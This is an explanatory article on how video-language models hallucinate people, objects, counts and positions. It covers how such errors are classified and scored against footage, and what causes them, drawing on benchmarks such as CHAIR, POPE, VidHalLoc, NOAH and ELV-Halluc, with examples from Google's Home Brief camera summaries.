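# Hallucinated people, objects, counts and positions in AI descriptions of video, and how to score them against the footage

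## How models describe video, and when a statement is unsupported

A video-language model takes video as input, usually as a sample of still frames, and produces text about it, such as a caption, a summary or an answer to a question. The text sometimes mentions people or objects that do not appear in the video, or gives the wrong number or position for those that do. Researchers call a statement a hallucination when the video does not support it. Measuring how often a model hallucinates requires comparing its statements with the footage.

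Google sells descriptions of this kind with its home security cameras. Google's *Gemini for Home* presents a feature called Home Brief, which selects events from the day's recordings and summarizes them in a few sentences. Gizmodo's *Google Nest Cam Outdoor (2025) Review* covers a week of using it. One day's brief began by describing a black cat that ran to the house and sat by the door, but the animal was the reviewer's dog. The brief then referred to "several" and later "various" dogs, when there were two. It described a person in a teal jacket leaving and someone with a backpack entering shortly afterwards, without identifying them as the same person. It also described somebody sitting down to look into a box, which nobody did.

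Other owners and testers saw similar errors. Android Authority quotes a user whose indoor cameras identified a passing car's headlights as a person moving in the room. In a 9to5Google test, the descriptions began calling a leaf blower a rake halfway through the job. These anecdotes don't provide an error rate. Google has since stopped generating descriptions for motion-only events and shortened the briefs, according to a later 9to5Google report. Sharma (2026) reported in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* that by November 2026 the descriptions could include sounds such as breaking glass.

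### From footage to text

The first step is frame sampling, choosing which still frames of a video the model receives. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025), a test of video descriptions, gave each model 16 frames per clip unless the model came with its own rule. A 60-second clip at 30 frames a second holds 1,800 frames, so 16 frames are 0.9 percent of the clip. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so far less information is lost than that figure suggests, but brief events can be missed. With even spacing, the 16 frames lie almost four seconds apart, and a person who crosses the picture in three seconds may not appear in any of them.

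Sixteen frames is not unusually low. According to *Select, Compress, Reinvest* (Khatri, 2026), systems for long video keep eight, 32 or 64 frames and space them evenly by default. Khatri's experiments suggest that the choice of frames matters more than their number. On hour-long videos, a model given eight frames picked for their relevance to the question answered 54.6 percent of questions correctly, against 47.7 percent with 16 evenly spaced frames. But this method needs a question, and a request to "describe this video" gives it very little to match frames against.

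Commercial services also sample frames. Google's Gemini models take one frame per second by default, which is 60 of the 1,800, and Google warns in its documentation that this may miss detail during rapid motion or quick scene changes. Several newer Gemini models also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model moves around the timeline and loads stretches as needed. In that mode, the clip's length alone isn't enough to work out which frames the model received.

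The frames then have to become something a language model can process. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) gives the conversion as a formula, to be read from the inside out:

Z = Π(E(U(F)))

F is the set of sampled frames. The patch embedding U cuts them into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, treating u consecutive frames as one unit. The vision encoder E updates each list using information from the others. The projector Π converts the results into the language model's input format. The output Z is a series of visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the tokens of the written prompt. If there are T frames and each unit yields b tokens, the language model receives (T/u) × b visual tokens.

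Every token takes computing time, so developers limit the number of tokens and must choose between more frames and sharper ones. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) used about 5,760 tokens to represent 16 frames at full resolution, 64 at half scale or 256 at quarter scale, which is 360, 90 or roughly 22 tokens per frame. More frames at lower resolution gave better results overall, but fewer, sharper frames worked better for tasks that depend on fine detail. Someone scoring descriptions should expect that a model may miss a visitor who came and went between two sampled frames, or a small object whose detail was lost when the frame was reduced to 22 tokens.

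The language model then generates the description one token at a time, and each token depends on the visual tokens, the prompt and the words already written. Errors can enter at any stage. *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the part that encodes the picture, the part that translates between picture and language, and the language model itself.

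### The terms, with one clip

Suppose a fixed camera films a driveway for 60 seconds. During the first 20 seconds, a woman carries a box from a parked van to the porch. At 0:40 a dog crosses the lawn, and nothing else happens.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The smallest statement that one can check on its own; papers also write "atomic fact" or "subclaim" | "A woman and a child unload a van" contains the claim "there is a child" |
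| Hallucination | A statement in a description that the video does not support | "Two dogs cross the lawn" |
| Omission | Something in the video that a description should have mentioned and did not | The description leaves out the dog |
| Cited segment | The stretch of video, given by start and end time, that a description names as evidence for a claim | 0:00–0:20, in "a woman carries a box (0:00–0:20)" |
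| Grounded claim | The cited segment supports it; otherwise the claim is ungrounded | "A woman carries a box", citing 0:00–0:20 |
| Fabricated claim | An ungrounded claim that no part of the video supports | "A child stands by the van", citing 0:00–0:20 |
| Misplaced claim | An ungrounded claim that is true of another part of the video | "A dog crosses the lawn", citing 0:00–0:20 |
| Entailment | The evidence, if accepted, makes the claim true | Frames of the woman with the box entail "someone is carrying something" |
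| Contradiction | The evidence, if accepted, makes the claim false | The same frames contradict "nobody is in the driveway" |
| Neutral | The evidence does not settle the claim | The same frames are neutral on "the woman lives here" |
| Reference description | A description that people wrote or corrected, used as a stand-in for the footage | An annotator's paragraph about the clip |
| Judge | The person or model that decides whether the evidence supports a claim | Someone who replays 0:00–0:20 and rules on the child |

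A misplaced claim is easy to confuse with a hallucination, but it is only ungrounded, because another part of the video supports it. A judge who watches only the cited 20 seconds cannot tell the misplaced dog from the fabricated child, so the judge needs to watch the rest of the clip too.

The definition in the table counts a statement as unsupported if the footage rules it out or cannot show whether it is true, so "the woman lives here" is unsupported even if she does. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise counts both cases as object hallucination in image captions. It calls the hallucination "intrinsic" when the object is definitely absent and "extrinsic" when nobody can verify the object from the picture.

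Precision and recall measure the two ways a description can fail. Precision is the share of a model's output that is correct, and recall is the share of the required content that the output includes. If a description of the driveway makes five claims and four are right, its precision is 80 percent. If the scorer required eight facts and the description covers four of them, its recall is 50 percent. Neither figure is much use alone. Rawal and colleagues point out that a model can avoid every falsehood by producing an empty text, so they score hallucination and omission as a pair. Papers also differ in whether they count objects, claims or whole sentences, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which was counted.

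### Why a timestamp looks like a check

A person who wrote "a woman in a red coat sets a box on the porch at 0:14" would probably have paused the video at 0:14, and readers naturally assume that the model checked it too. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, argues that this makes timestamps worse than useless when nobody verifies them, because they raise trust without raising accuracy. Kumar did not measure readers' trust, so the claim that timestamps raise it is a plausible assumption. The claim that a model can give a timestamp without checking the video follows from how systems produce timestamps.

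Kumar's own pipeline, for example, takes a frame every five seconds, has a vision model caption each frame, and stores the captions with their times. To answer a question, it retrieves the five captions closest to the question in meaning. A language model then drafts an answer as a list of claims and attaches to each the time of the caption it drew on. At this point the timestamp records where the caption came from, but nothing has compared the claim with the frame. A model that generates its description directly from visual tokens gives even less assurance, because it generates the timestamp "0:14" the same way it generates the words "red coat".

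Kumar tried the pipeline on a ten-minute cartoon, and some of his questions were about things that never appear in it, such as the colour of a car or the actions of a dragon. The language model replied with 14 claims, each with a timestamp. He then had software compare every claim with its cited frame, and 11 failed. He read the other three and found them evasive but true. He used one film, small models and questions designed to mislead, so the proportion doesn't show how a leading commercial model would handle an ordinary request. The test does show that a model can attach a timestamp to a fabricated claim. An agentic model that loads extra frames before answering has better evidence, but loading frames is not the same as checking each finished sentence against them.

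### CHAIR, POPE and what video adds

The measurements began with photographs. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, proposed a metric called CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It consists of two ratios:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

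One of the paper's examples is a caption about a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. The caption mentions three objects, and one of them, the bench, is not in the photograph, so CHAIRi is 0.33. The caption's only sentence contains a false object, so CHAIRs is 1. Older metrics, which score a caption by its similarity to captions that people wrote, could miss this error. One of them, CIDEr, gave the bench caption 0.87 and a correct caption of the same photograph 0.54.

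CHAIR checks captions by matching words. It reduces each noun to the singular, uses a list of synonyms to map it to one of 80 object types ("player" becomes "person"), and looks for that type in the image's object labels and in captions written by people. Rohrbach and colleagues tested captioning models on a standard set of photographs and found that 7.4 to 17.7 percent of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model.

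Five years later, Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that the score depended heavily on the wording of the request. When they changed "a short caption" to "a brief description", the CHAIRi of the model LLaVA rose from 10.5 to 18.8 percent. Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), replaces the caption with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are present, and half are about absent ones. The test has three versions, which choose the absent objects at random, from the most common types, or from those that usually appear with the objects in the picture. Several early models answered "yes" to almost everything. One answered "yes" to every question in the last two versions, which are harder, and so scored exactly 50 percent on each.

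Both tests remain in use for still images. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports CHAIR scores, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE.

Neither method was designed to catch the errors in the Home Brief. CHAIR would reduce "several dogs" to "dog", find a dog in the labels and record no error. It would also reduce both the person in the teal jacket and the person with the backpack to "person", and record no error because a person was there. Li and colleagues explicitly leave the number and position of objects to future work.

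Ullah and Mohanta (2022) counted false actions as well as false objects as hallucinations in *Thinking Hallucination for Video Captioning*, which they believed to be the first attempt at the problem for video. CHAIR relies on object labels that video captioning datasets did not have, so they took their lists of objects and actions from human captions. Such a list can confirm that a dog appears somewhere in the clip but not when, so it isn't enough to check a claim that cites 0:00–0:20.

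Counting people in a video also differs from counting them in a photograph, because the same person can appear more than once. Someone can leave the frame and come back two minutes later with a backpack, and a judge has to decide whether the footage shows one person or two before scoring the count.

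## Deciding what counts as an error about who, what, how many or where

Two careful annotators can watch the same clip, read the same description and still report different numbers of errors. For example, a Home Brief described a reviewer's dog as a black cat. One annotator might record this as a cat that doesn't exist, and another as a real animal with the wrong name. They disagree only about how to classify the mistake, so they need to settle the types of error before they start counting.

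### Five types of error

In *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026), Chen, Mahmood and Dras sort errors into eight types. Their benchmark, VidHalLoc, tests hallucination detectors on 2,000 pairs of answers about videos, with one true and one false answer in each pair. Three types cover actions, the order of events and camera movement. The table gives the other five, which cover people and objects. Its examples use the driveway clip with the woman, the van and the dog, with the added detail that the woman's coat is blue.

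| Type | What is wrong | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The description invents a person, object or scene, or denies one that is there | "There is no child by the van" | "There is a child by the van" |
| Category | The thing is there, but it is of another kind | "A dog crosses the lawn" | "A cat crosses the lawn" |
| Quantity | The number of distinct visible people or objects | "One dog crosses the lawn" | "Two dogs cross the lawn" |
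| Attribute | A visible property, such as colour, clothing, posture or being open or closed | "The woman's coat is blue" | "The woman's coat is red" |
| Static relation | The position of one thing relative to another | "The woman is outside the van" | "The woman is inside the van" |

Each type has a fixed form. A quantity claim has three parts (a set of things, a stretch of time and a number), and the false answer changes only the number. All five forms include a time, because "there is one dog" is false for the first 20 seconds of the driveway clip and true at 0:40. A position claim also needs two things, such as a woman and a van, so "a man stands in the top left corner" doesn't fit the scheme as written. The simplest fix is to treat the frame as the second thing.

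Some boundaries are less obvious. Chen and colleagues treat a person's apparent gender or age as an attribute, so "man" for "woman" is an attribute error, while "cat" for "dog" is a category error. Posture is also an attribute, but movement is an action. The Home Brief described somebody sitting down to look into a box when nobody had done so, which was an action error as long as somebody was there.

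Two workers independently classified 800 of the pairs. Across the five types, their agreement ranged from 96 percent of pairs (category) to 100 percent (quantity). That is very high, but the workers saw the true and false answers together, so they could see exactly which detail had changed. An annotator checking a real description has only the false version. The annotator can recover this advantage by writing down the smallest correction that would make the claim true and classifying the error by what changed. If the only possible correction is to delete the claim, the error is one of existence. Annotators for *ZINA* (2025), a project on errors in image captions, did something similar by clicking the incorrect word in the caption. If a caption mentioned "an apple on the table" and the apple was somewhere else, they clicked "on".

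### What other schemes merge or leave out

Two older benchmarks divide the same errors differently. *VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced five types that researchers still use, for example in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026). HAVEN, from *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2025), has three types.

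| Error | VidHalLoc | VideoHallucer | HAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented person or object | Existence | Object-relation | Object |
| The wrong kind of thing | Category | Object-relation | Object |
| The wrong number | Quantity | Semantic detail | Object, scene or event, with "capability" as the cause |
| The wrong colour or clothing | Attribute | Semantic detail | Object |
| The wrong position | Static relation | Object-relation | Not named |
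| The wrong person | Outside the scheme | Object-relation, if the person is the subject of the relation | Not named |

VideoHallucer's "semantic detail" combines counts, attributes, on-screen text, camera angle and setting, so a low score could mean that a model cannot count or that it cannot read. Combining them also makes it hard to tell what the benchmark covers. The original paper has examples of both attributes and relations, but Chen and colleagues list the benchmark as testing attributes and not spatial relations, while *Learning to Decode Against Compositional Hallucination in Video Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Zha and colleagues, 2026) lists it as testing relations and not attributes.

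Wang and colleagues also apply the division between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations to video. Intrinsic hallucinations are contradicted by the footage, and extrinsic ones are impossible to check. Their extrinsic questions have little to do with who or what is in view. They cut one of the last steps from each of 150 instructional videos and asked whether, based on the video, a person should take that step. For the other 50 videos, which were lectures, they asked whether the lecture had taught some fact.

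With people, the answer depends on how much the camera shows. If the whole driveway is in view and empty apart from the woman and the van, the footage contradicts "a child stands by the van". If the van blocks part of the view, "a child stands behind the van" may be impossible to check. *CounterVid* (Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) later redefined intrinsic hallucinations as misdescribing what is present and extrinsic ones as fabricating what is absent. An invented child on an open driveway is intrinsic under the original definition and extrinsic under the new one, so two papers could report different extrinsic rates for identical output. Annotators can avoid this by recording the type of each error and, separately, whether the footage contradicts the claim or doesn't show enough to check it.

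HAVEN's three types are object, scene and event. Object errors include the emotions that characters display, as well as presence, size, colour and shape. Scene errors concern the setting, such as describing an indoor scene as outdoors. Miscounts are classified separately by cause, under "capability deficiencies", which covers 1,107 of the 3,363 object questions. Gao and colleagues report accuracy for each combination of cause and type, so a reader can approximate a score for counting. But cause is a poor label for an annotator to apply. Someone who reads "four cars" and sees three knows that the number is wrong, but can't know whether the model miscounted or relied on patterns from its training.

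### Where a wrongly identified person belongs

Suppose a man is also in the driveway, and the description reads "the man carries the box" when the woman carries it. This error fits none of the five types, because the man and the box both exist, there is one of each, and nothing about their appearance or position is wrong. Chen and colleagues excluded such cases on purpose, telling the AI agents that built their pairs to reject errors about which entity a phrase refers to and errors about who performed an action. If the woman were alone, "man" would be a wrong attribute.

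Other schemes cover identity but define it differently. *ZINA* has a "factual" label for errors about named entities and identities. Xing and colleagues define an object error as one about the "presence or identity of physical entities", so an invented man and a misidentified man count as the same type of error. The closest match is "referential inconsistency", a type in *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hallucination in video models. It includes treating different individuals in different scenes as the same person. The survey found only three benchmarks that explicitly test for it. One of them, EGOILLUSION, checks whether models confuse the person wearing the camera with somebody else.

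That definition covers two people merged into one, but descriptions of home camera footage also turn one person into two. It therefore makes sense to add a sixth type, identity, for four mistakes: a wrong name, the wrong person performing an action, two people merged, and one person split. A name is unsupported unless the footage gives it or the model had a list of known faces that the judge can also consult.

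The Home Brief that failed to connect the person in the teal jacket with the "someone" carrying a backpack is harder to classify, because "someone" doesn't strictly mean a different person. The fairest score is an omission, since the brief left out a connection that a useful summary would have made. If it had read "another person" or given a total of two, it would have contained an identity error.

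### Rules for hard cases

Chen and colleagues could discard awkward examples, and they excluded heavily hidden or changing groups from their quantity pairs. But someone scoring a model's description has to deal with whatever the model wrote. Many of the rules this requires are conventions, and a different rule might work as well if every annotator applies it.

A partly hidden person counts as present if any visible part is recognisably human. A hand on the edge of a door supports "someone is at the door" but doesn't show whether "a woman is at the door" is true. A person who has walked out of the frame is no longer present, although a claim about the whole clip may still include them. For counts, annotators should record any uncertainty in the footage. If three people are in plain view and a dark shape in the van's window may be a fourth, then "two people" is false, "at least three" is true,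 and "three" and "four" are both neutral.

People in posters and on screens don't count as people in the scene. Chen and colleagues treat what a display shows as an attribute of the display, and the same approach works for posters and photographs. If a room is empty but a man is on the television, "a television shows a man" is correct, while "a man is in the room" is an existence error. Mirrors are different because they reflect a real person. A woman and her reflection are one woman, so "two women" is a quantity error. If only the reflection is in the frame, "a woman" is still correct, but the footage may not show where she is standing.

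Each vague quantity word needs a range, chosen before scoring. If "several" means three or more, the Home Brief's "several" dogs is a quantity error, because there were two. "A crowd" could be true of ten or more people and false of fewer than five, with the cases in between left unscored. These thresholds are arbitrary. Reporting vague and exact counts separately is also worthwhile, because otherwise a model could lower its error rate by replacing numbers with "several".

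Left and right are ambiguous because a woman facing the camera has her left hand on the right side of the picture. VidHalLoc's relations include "left" and "right", but the definition doesn't specify whose left or right is meant. A workable default is the viewer's side for positions ("a man to the left of the van") and the subject's own side for body parts ("in her left hand"). If the description specifies a side, as in "on the driver's left", the annotator should follow it. When the camera moves, left and right can swap within seconds, so the claim also needs a time.

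Position claims can also be ambiguous. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) includes an audit of 600 questions about computer-generated scenes for which a complete list of objects exists. Of its 150 questions about relations, 94 were faulty. The wording of 70 fitted more than one object, and the other 24 had more than one correct answer. None of the 150 counting questions was faulty. An annotator should therefore first identify which van or man the claim is about. A true relation should then count as correct even if another also describes the scene, since a man can be both behind a van and to its left.

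Calling a husky a "wolf" is a category error, because an animal is there but the description gives the wrong kind. If no animal were there, "wolf" would be an existence error. Huang and colleagues separate distortion from fabrication in a similar way, by asking whether any visual evidence exists for what the model described. To mark a category error, the annotator must be able to tell a husky from a wolf in the footage. If the picture is too blurred, both words are neutral and only something like "a large dog-like animal" is supported. A more general word isn't an error, so "dog" is correct for a husky. Annotators are likely to disagree about some category errors. In the VidHalLoc audit, one author's independent labels matched the original label for 93 percent of category errors and for at least 99 percent of each of the other four types.

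Like "the woman lives here", "they are a family" goes beyond what a camera can show. The footage may support "two adults and two children walk to the door together", but the family relationship is neutral, and so unsupported, unless other evidence such as on-screen text or speech establishes it. That may seem harsh, and Wang and colleagues note that unverifiable additions can be acceptable in conversation, though they are unwanted in a summary. Marking such claims as inferences lets a reader separate them from invented people. Similarly, "she is smiling" describes something visible, while "she is happy" is usually an inference, although HAVEN treats both as matters of fact about an object.

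A false denial is an existence error. "Nobody is in the driveway" is false while the woman is there, whereas a description that never mentions her only omits her. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction, except for descriptions that claim to be complete. For example, "The only thing that happens is that a dog crosses the lawn" denies the woman's presence without mentioning her.

Whether a caption omits a detail or gets it wrong can also affect its score. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an image caption and asked it multiple-choice questions about the image. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong answer 0. If the model chose "cannot answer from the caption", the caption earned slightly more than the average score from random guessing. On a question with four options, it earned 0.30. A caption that left out a detail therefore scored better than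 one that got it wrong. That seems right for a description that people may act on, although an empty caption would then earn close to 0.30 on every four-option question. Totalling omissions and errors separately avoids having to decide how to weight one against the other.

### One mistake, several errors

Return to the original clip, with the woman alone in the driveway, and suppose a model writes: "Two people are in the driveway. A woman carries a box, and a man in a green hat stands to the left of the van." One way to split this gives six claims:

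1. There are two people.
2. There is a woman.
3. She carries a box.
4. There is a man.
5. He wears a green hat.
6. He stands to the left of the van.

Claims 2 and 3 are true. The other four are false, but the model made only one independent mistake, which was inventing the man. His hat, his position and the total of two all follow from it. The error rate depends on what the scorer does with those three dependent claims:

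| Method | False claims | Claims in total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every false claim | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| Count the mistake once and remove the dependent claims from the total | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Count the mistake once and keep all claims in the total | 1 | 6 | 17% |

*FIHA* (2024), a method for testing image models with questions, arranges the questions in trees. Each tree has a question about an object's existence at the root, with questions about the object's attributes and relations attached to it. If the model gets the existence question wrong, every other question in that tree also counts as wrong, without further checks. This avoids asking whether an invented man's hat is green. It also reflects how much false information the reader receives. A homeowner who goes looking for an invented man in a green hat has been given false information about both the man and his clothing.

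Counting every false claim can mislead when comparing models. Suppose one model invents a man and gives him four details, while another invents three strangers and gives them none. The first model gets five errors and the second gets three, although for a security camera, three imaginary visitors are probably worse than one. Counting each invented person as one error ranks the second model as worse, but it also lets a model add any number of false details about that person without penalty. If those details aren't counted as errors, it is better to leave them out of the total number of claims too, because including them lowers the error rate.

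Annotators who record which claim each dependent error follows from can report both the number of independent mistakes and the share of all claims that are false, so they don't have to choose between the two in advance. The first figure is better for comparing how often models hallucinate, and the second for judging how much of a description a reader can believe.

Because the other claims depend on the cat, the disagreement about it also affects the number of errors. If the annotator decides that the model invented a cat, "black", "ran to the house" and "sat by the door" are also wrong, and the sentence contains four errors. If the annotator decides that the model misnamed the dog, those details describe a real animal and may all be true, which leaves one error. When something in the footage fits most of the description, misnaming is more plausible, and the annotator should check each detail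 against the dog.

Errors in the same sentence can be independent. If a description says "A man in a red coat carries two boxes" and the footage shows a woman in a blue coat carrying one box, each of the three mistakes could have occurred without the others, so all three count. VidHalLoc doesn't address such sentences, because each of its false answers changes a single detail. Xing and colleagues wrote questions that combine several types of error, and labelled each question with every type involved. Annotators can label the claims in a description the same way, and link any error that exists only because of another to the error that caused it.

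## Why models report people and objects that are not there

Several things can lead a model to describe a visitor who never came. The frames it received may have skipped the relevant moment or shown it too small to make out. A visitor may have seemed likely in that setting or necessary to the story. The visitor may appear in another part of the video, or an on-screen caption may have mentioned one. Researchers have tested these causes by changing one thing about a video and comparing a model's answers. Most of the experiments use yes/no or multiple-choice questions, and some concern actions instead of people or objects, so they are better evidence that a cause exists than of how often it affects ordinary descriptions.

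### Missing and unreadable frames

Whether a sampler can miss an event depends on how long the event lasts and how far apart the frames are. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, express this as a coverage ratio:

ρ = d ÷ Δ = (d × k) ÷ L

Here d is the length of the event, Δ the gap between frames, k the number of frames and L the length of the video. Evenly spaced frames can miss an event only if ρ is below 1. For the person who takes three seconds to cross the picture in a 60-second clip, 16 frames give a ρ of 0.8. If the crossing starts at a random moment, the frames will miss it about one time in five.

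Cao and colleagues tested how models answer when the sampled frames miss an event. They inserted two short action clips into a longer background video and asked nine open models which action came first. They kept the number of frames at 16 but shifted the sampling times, so that the frames showed either both actions or neither. Each video had a twin with the two actions swapped. When the frames showed both actions, five models gave the right order about 73 to 83 percent of the time. When they showed neither, a video and its twin looked identical, so no model could beat chance. Replacing the two frames that showed the actions with background also brought the five models down to chance, while replacing two other frames barely affected their accuracy.

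The other four models scored at or near chance even with both actions in view, so a model can receive a frame without using it. Extra frames can also keep a model from using the relevant ones. When the researchers lengthened the video and raised the number of frames from 16 to 24, with both actions still in view, one model's accuracy fell from about 76 to 53 percent.

Missing frames explain omissions more easily than inventions, because invented content has to come from somewhere else. In this experiment, it could come from the user. When the question confidently stated the order of two actions and the frames showed neither, eight of the nine models agreed with the stated order 83 to 98 percent of the time. The models had to choose an order, so the test does not measure how often they would have said they could not tell.

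*NOAH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from free descriptions. It varied the number of frames and used a language model to compare the resulting captions with lists of events in the videos. On average, 36.7 percent of the events in mPLUG-Owl3's captions were hallucinated with eight frames, compared with 21.5 percent with 64. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's rate fell from 43.1 percent to 34.4 percent at 32 frames, then rose to 36.7 percent at 64.

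Better frames can improve a model's counts or make them worse. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tests how well models count events. In its tests, giving a Gemini model a group of frames around every bounce of a ball raised its share of exactly correct counts from 19.5 to 68.6 percent. On a different task, the same kind of help lowered the share from 36.8 to 6.3 percent.

There is less evidence about size. Cao and colleagues mention lost spatial detail as another way evidence can be lost, but they did not test it. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment showing that models can also fail for reasons other than size. The researchers drew a coloured line that continued from one frame into another and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B which region it connected to. When the line crossed between frames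 that the model encodes in separate groups, the model failed at every thickness from one to ten pixels. It could follow a line within one group, so the problem was combining the groups.

When an error involves something brief or small, the scorer should check the frames the model received, if the system reveals them. If a dog appears in the footage but in none of those frames, the model never received an image of it.

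### Guessing from the setting

A model learns from its training data which things usually appear together, such as a car in a driveway or a stove in a kitchen. If the visual evidence is weak, or the model gives it little weight, the model can describe the likely object even when it is absent. One version of the POPE test checks for this by asking about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the image.

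*No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced VidPair-Halluc, a benchmark of 1,000 pairs of videos with nearly the same setting but different events. A language model wrote short stories with a blank that could be filled in different ways, so that a woman either chooses or folds a dress, for example. Image and video generators then produced a 15-second video for each version, and reviewers removed pairs whose backgrounds differed too much. Pairs with a shared scene scored 0.94 on one measure of image similarity, compared with 0.21 for random pairs.

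A model that relied only on the background would give the same answer for both videos in a pair, so it would be wrong about one of them. A model earns credit on the main yes/no score only when it answers a question correctly for both videos in a pair, or answers every question about one video correctly. The 15 models scored between 18 and 49 percent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, and people scored 74 percent.

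The low scores do not prove that the models were guessing from the background, because a model that could not make out the dress would also fail. Huang, Chen and colleagues base their explanation partly on one model, Qwen2.5-VL, whose internal representations barely differed between the two versions. This could be because the model picks up the room and ignores the action, or because its vision encoder is weak. The human score also suggests that some questions were hard or unclear, and about a third of the benchmark concerns changes over time.

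REVEAL, the benchmark from Sethuraman and colleagues, replaced cooking videos with ten seconds of black frames and asked which step came first, which came last, or what the order was. The questions listed steps in an order that suggested an answer, but the correct choice was the option for not being able to tell. People always chose it. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 9.3 percent of the time, GPT-5-nano 56.8 percent, and the four other models 14 to 18 percent. Across this test and two related ones, which used shuffled and unrelated videos, 56 to 70 percent of the models' errors were the answer that a normal recipe would suggest.

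The black frames show that a model can answer a question about a video with no visual evidence. But the questions were about cooking steps and supplied most of the content themselves, so the result does not show how often a model asked to "describe this video" would report a stove in black frames. By contrast, another REVEAL test found that at least one model could notice things that did not fit the scene when asked to look for anomalies. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3 percent of the out-of-place objects, colour shifts and visual noise added to videos, close to the 93 percent that people detected. Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected only 19.3 percent.

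If an invented object is typical of the place, the setting may have prompted the model to report it, particularly if the description gives no specific details about the object. This is easier to check with a fixed camera, which has recorded the same background on other days. If the model also reports a parked car in footage of the empty driveway from those days, the driveway itself may be prompting the claim.

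### Completing the story

If a woman stands by a van in one shot and on a porch with a box in the next, a fluent description will probably include her carrying the box there, whether or not the video shows it. Lee and colleagues call this preference for a coherent story a "narrative prior" and argue that it makes models add connecting events and leave out events that do not fit. In one of their examples, the caption for a vacuum cleaner advertisement omits a shot of a noise meter.

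NOAH contains 9,000 edited videos, made by inserting clips into 1,000 originals. Each original has nine versions, in which the inserted clip is very similar, moderately similar or dissimilar to the video and appears at the start, middle or end. At least one hallucinated event appeared in 44 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's captions and 49 percent of GPT-4o's. The open models ranged from 67 to 89 percent. These figures include errors from every cause, so they do not isolate the effect of the insertion.

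A smaller experiment with three open models does address that. Each model first described eight frames from the original video, then the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. The average share of hallucinated events rose from 48.3 to 52.3 percent for Video-LLaVA, from 46.3 to 47.9 percent for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 24.9 to 26.6 percent for LLaVA-OneVision. These increases support the theory, but they are small compared with the errors the models already made. An unrelated frame also gives a model something new to misread, which would raise the share even if the model were not inventing a story.

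The models also left out the inserted event more often when it was part of the longer video than when the clip was shown alone. Video-LLaVA's omission rate rose from 80.8 to 90.7 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute this to narrative coherence, but the whole difference could come from the number of frames, since the model received eight frames of the clip on its own and only one in the edited video.

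REVEAL tests story completion more directly by cutting an important step out of a video and presenting the rest as complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a summary free of unsupported content for 38 percent of the videos, compared with 78 percent for people. When choosing the correct sequence from four options, it scored 70 percent and people scored 82 percent. The model seems more likely to add the expected step when it writes freely. But the automatic judge penalized any unsupported content, so not every failure was an invention of the missing step.

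This cause shows up in descriptions as an invented event that links two real ones, often at a cut or a gap between frames. For example, "She closes the van and walks to the porch" may be invented if the footage shows only the open van and then the porch. A model can also invent people and objects this way, such as a person to explain how a box got onto a porch.

### The right object in the wrong event

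Sometimes the wrong detail comes from another part of the video. In an example from *ELV-Halluc* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a news host holds a sheet of paper during one item, and Starbucks comes up in a later one. A model asked about the first item says that the host is holding a Starbucks cup. *ELV-Halluc* calls this a semantic aggregation hallucination, in which the model recognises what is in the individual frames but groups it into events incorrectly.

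Their benchmark uses 200 YouTube videos, averaging about 11 minutes, that each show separate events on one topic. For each selected event, they took a correct caption and made two false versions. For instance, one correct caption described a basketball player dribbling past Marreese Speights. One false version replaced Speights with Shaun Livingston, who appears in another event, and the other replaced him with Kevin Durant, who appears in none of the video's captions. They paired each false version with the correct caption, and the model had to accept the correct caption and reject the false one to get the pair right.

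If a model falls for Durant, it cannot have taken him from another event. If it falls for Livingston, any cause is possible, including confusion between events. Lu and colleagues therefore estimate the contribution of that confusion from the difference in accuracy:

SAH ratio = (OutAcc − InAcc) ÷ (1 − InAcc)

InAcc is the accuracy on pairs whose false detail comes from the same video, and OutAcc is the accuracy on pairs whose false detail comes from outside it. For visual details such as colour and position, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an InAcc of 10.2 percent and an OutAcc of 26 percent. The 15.8-point gap is about 18 percent of the model's 89.8 percent error rate on same-video pairs. Across all kinds of detail, this ratio was 8.8 percent for the same model and ranged from −0.6 to 9.8 percent across the 16 models. A share of errors cannot be negative, so small ratios are best read as no measurable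 effect.

Low accuracy makes some of the ratios hard to interpret. GPT-4o had a ratio of 1.0 percent, but it got fewer than 9 percent of the pairs right, while random "yes" or "no" answers would get 25 percent. It must usually have given the true and false captions the same answer, so its results could differ little between the two kinds of false detail. Its low ratio is therefore not evidence that it can distinguish between events.

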